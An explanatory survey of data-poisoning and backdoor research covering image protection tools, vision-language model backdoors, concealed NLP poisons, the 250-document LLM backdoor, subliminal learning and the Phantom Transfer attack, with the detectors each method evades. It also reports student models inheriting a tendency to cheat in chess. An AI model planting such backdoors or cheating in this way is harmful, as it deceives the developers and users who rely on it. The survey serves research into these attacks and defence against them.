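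Anyone with a copy of the protection tool can produce as many examples as they like, each with its clean original for comparison, whereas the detector SAGE had only two known poisons. A shared tool also alters every picture in much the same way. Martin and colleagues found that the alterations made by Glaze and Nightshade have a regular structure tied to the picture's content, and that applying one tool after the other makes this structure easier to detect.

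An attacker who keeps a new method private gives the defender no examples of it. LightShed's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that developers could catch an unknown attack. A single LightShed model can recognize several protection tools, but its designers had access to those tools. According to the LightShed project's website, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total, so neither method can be kept secret now.

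Removing an alteration may not require examples. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". This method removed the protection of six schemes and required no knowledge of how they worked. Nightshade was not one of the six. A developer would also have to process every picture this way, which could be expensive for a collection of hundreds of millions.

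### Models that describe pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and a question, and answer in text. *Shadowcast* (2024) introduced an attack that poisons them with pictures and matching text. The attacker can make the model misidentify what a picture shows, as in attacks on classifiers, or give misleading answers to ordinary questions. A later attack, CBV, uses an image generator to plant a clean-label backdoor.

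There is less evidence on whether defenders can detect such attacks. *HalluProbe* reports over 90% accuracy in identifying backdoored vision-language models, in tests of six attacks on three models. The method adds noise to ordinary pictures, which makes the model guess more, and checks whether one word keeps appearing in the answers. A repeated word suggests a backdoor because training on changed labels tends to make a model overuse the attacker's chosen word.

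The tests mostly cover attacks that change labels. In a clean-label backdoor, the chosen word already fits the training pictures, so the model might be less likely to overuse it. It is unknown whether the method would still work in that case.

### Poisons that never mention the trigger

Text is harder to alter unnoticed than a picture, because an attacker cannot make imperceptibly small changes to a word as they can to a pixel's color. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead tried to hide the connection between the poisoned examples and the phrase they target. They attacked a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, so that it would call any review mentioning "James Bond: No Time to Die" positive.

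The researchers started with negative sentences about the film, labeled them "positive", and replaced one word at a time until no words from the title remained. To choose each replacement, they estimated how candidate words would affect the attack after one more training step, then tried the 50 most promising. MetaPoison uses a similar estimate of how changes will affect later training, but it can adjust pixel values continuously.

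With 50 poisons added to 67,439 training examples, the model classified 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive. The rate was 100% when the poisons contained the film's title, so concealing the title roughly halved the attack's success rate. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The team also used 150 poisons that did not mention the iPhone to make a language model write negative text about it in nearly 20% of samples.

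A developer who noticed the strange predictions and searched the training data for the film's title would find none of these poisons. But they are not clean-label, since one contains the words "a big fat waste of time" and is labeled "positive". Many are also not fluent English.

The poisoned sentences were hard to find automatically. Wallace and colleagues used a language model to rank 6,970 training sentences by how unlikely their wording was. The top 622 included only 18 of the 50 poisons, because genuine reviews contain odd phrasing too. A defender who already knew the trigger phrase could instead look for training sentences close to the misclassified ones in feature space. This method found 42 poisons, but someone had to inspect 1,555 sentences to find them.

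### The 250-document result

Later work found that an attacker may need very few documents to poison a large language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to plant a backdoor in each. They succeeded at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

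These documents were not clean-label either. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then hundreds of randomly chosen word fragments. The backdoor made the model produce similar gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. Anyone reading one of the documents would notice the gibberish, so the result does not show that 250 normal-looking documents would be enough.

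*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) describes an attack closer to clean-label poisoning. The poisoned examples are all harmless questions with harmless answers, but after training, the trigger makes the model respond to harmful requests.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up another model's trait from data with no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

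1. Instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same original model but never sees the instruction.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 10,000 lists and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. With the model's default instructions and wolves as the teacher's favorite, the share of the student's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

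The effect was fragile. The team trained the student with LoRA, and the result depended on the rank of the correction to the weights, which limits how complex the correction can be. The share was 50.4% at rank 32 but only 1% at rank 2 and about 10% at rank 512. Across the animals tested, the effect disappeared when the team retrained all the weights. The share also fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the team tested the student without the standing instruction it had seen in training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud".

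The teacher and the student also have to be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer when a Qwen student was trained on number lists from an OLMo model, or the reverse. The Qwen student, for example, named cats 2.0% of the time before training on OLMo's numbers and 1.2% after. One proposed explanation is that a model's weights contain accidental links between certain numbers and unrelated words. A student with the same starting weights has the same links, so learning the teacher's numbers also shifts its preferences.

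Subliminal learning differs from attacks such as gradient matching because nobody calculates an alteration for each example. The teacher generates the data, and its preference slightly changes which numbers it chooses across thousands of lists, so a detector may have no unusual list to find. The transfer can also happen by accident when a developer trains one model on the output of another. An attacker would have to know which model the developer was starting from and supply much of the new training data.

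Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that more complex traits can pass between related models:

- **A skill.** They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.
- **A backdoor.** The teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on its number lists did the same for 23.5% of such prompts, and for none with male names.
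- **A tendency to cheat.** The teacher cheated in a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

The backdoor and chess figures come from student models trained on both the teacher's text and the probabilities the teacher gave, at each step, to its 32 most likely next words or word fragments. An attacker who only posts text online cannot supply those probabilities. The backdoor also transferred through number lists alone, but that experiment used 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000.

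Filtering a teacher model's text may not keep a hidden trait out of a student, because the trait can spread even when the student never trains on that text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait reached a student through the scores that another model gave to the student's own answers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes STIFLE, a method that can identify and block subliminal transfer without making the student worse at its task.

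### Ordinary answers with a hidden preference

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into an attack that works between unrelated models. They told a teacher model to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer a standard set of general instructions concisely. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns linked to the target or that another language model flagged as even slightly favorable to it. The remaining answers suited their prompts. For example, when asked what an API is, the teacher replied "A software intermediary."

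Students trained on these answers often named the target when asked for a favorite country, religion or leader, while students trained on clean answers almost never did. The attack worked on GPT-4.1 even when the teacher was Google's Gemma 3. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after three treatments of the Gemma data. The informed filter was a language model that was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked.

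| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, and a less informed version flagged at least as large a share of clean data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did not stop the attack on a smaller version of GPT-4.1 either. Paraphrasing reduced the effect most, but much of it remained.

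Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, which would explain why the two models need not be related. Some of the answers that the informed filter removed fit this idea. One list of things people forget to buy for a party included "bin liners", a British term that the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". But the researchers have not identified what transmits the preference in the remaining answers.

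Unless the team stated otherwise, these datasets consisted entirely of poisons, which gives an attacker far more control than the 1% common in image experiments. A screen for unusual examples would also have no clean majority to compare them with. In tests with mixed data, the share of poisons mattered more than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 examples worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their gibberish backdoor. If the share matters more, the attack would be harder against a large dataset. The team did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisons.

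Questioning the finished model was more informative than filtering its training data. When the team asked models directly about their preferences, a language model acting as judge found a problem in every evaluation of the basic attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The team then used 25,000 poisons among 50,000 examples to train a model that favored Catholicism when someone mentioned Reagan. Direct questions were much less effective at exposing this version because its preference stayed mostly hidden without that trigger.
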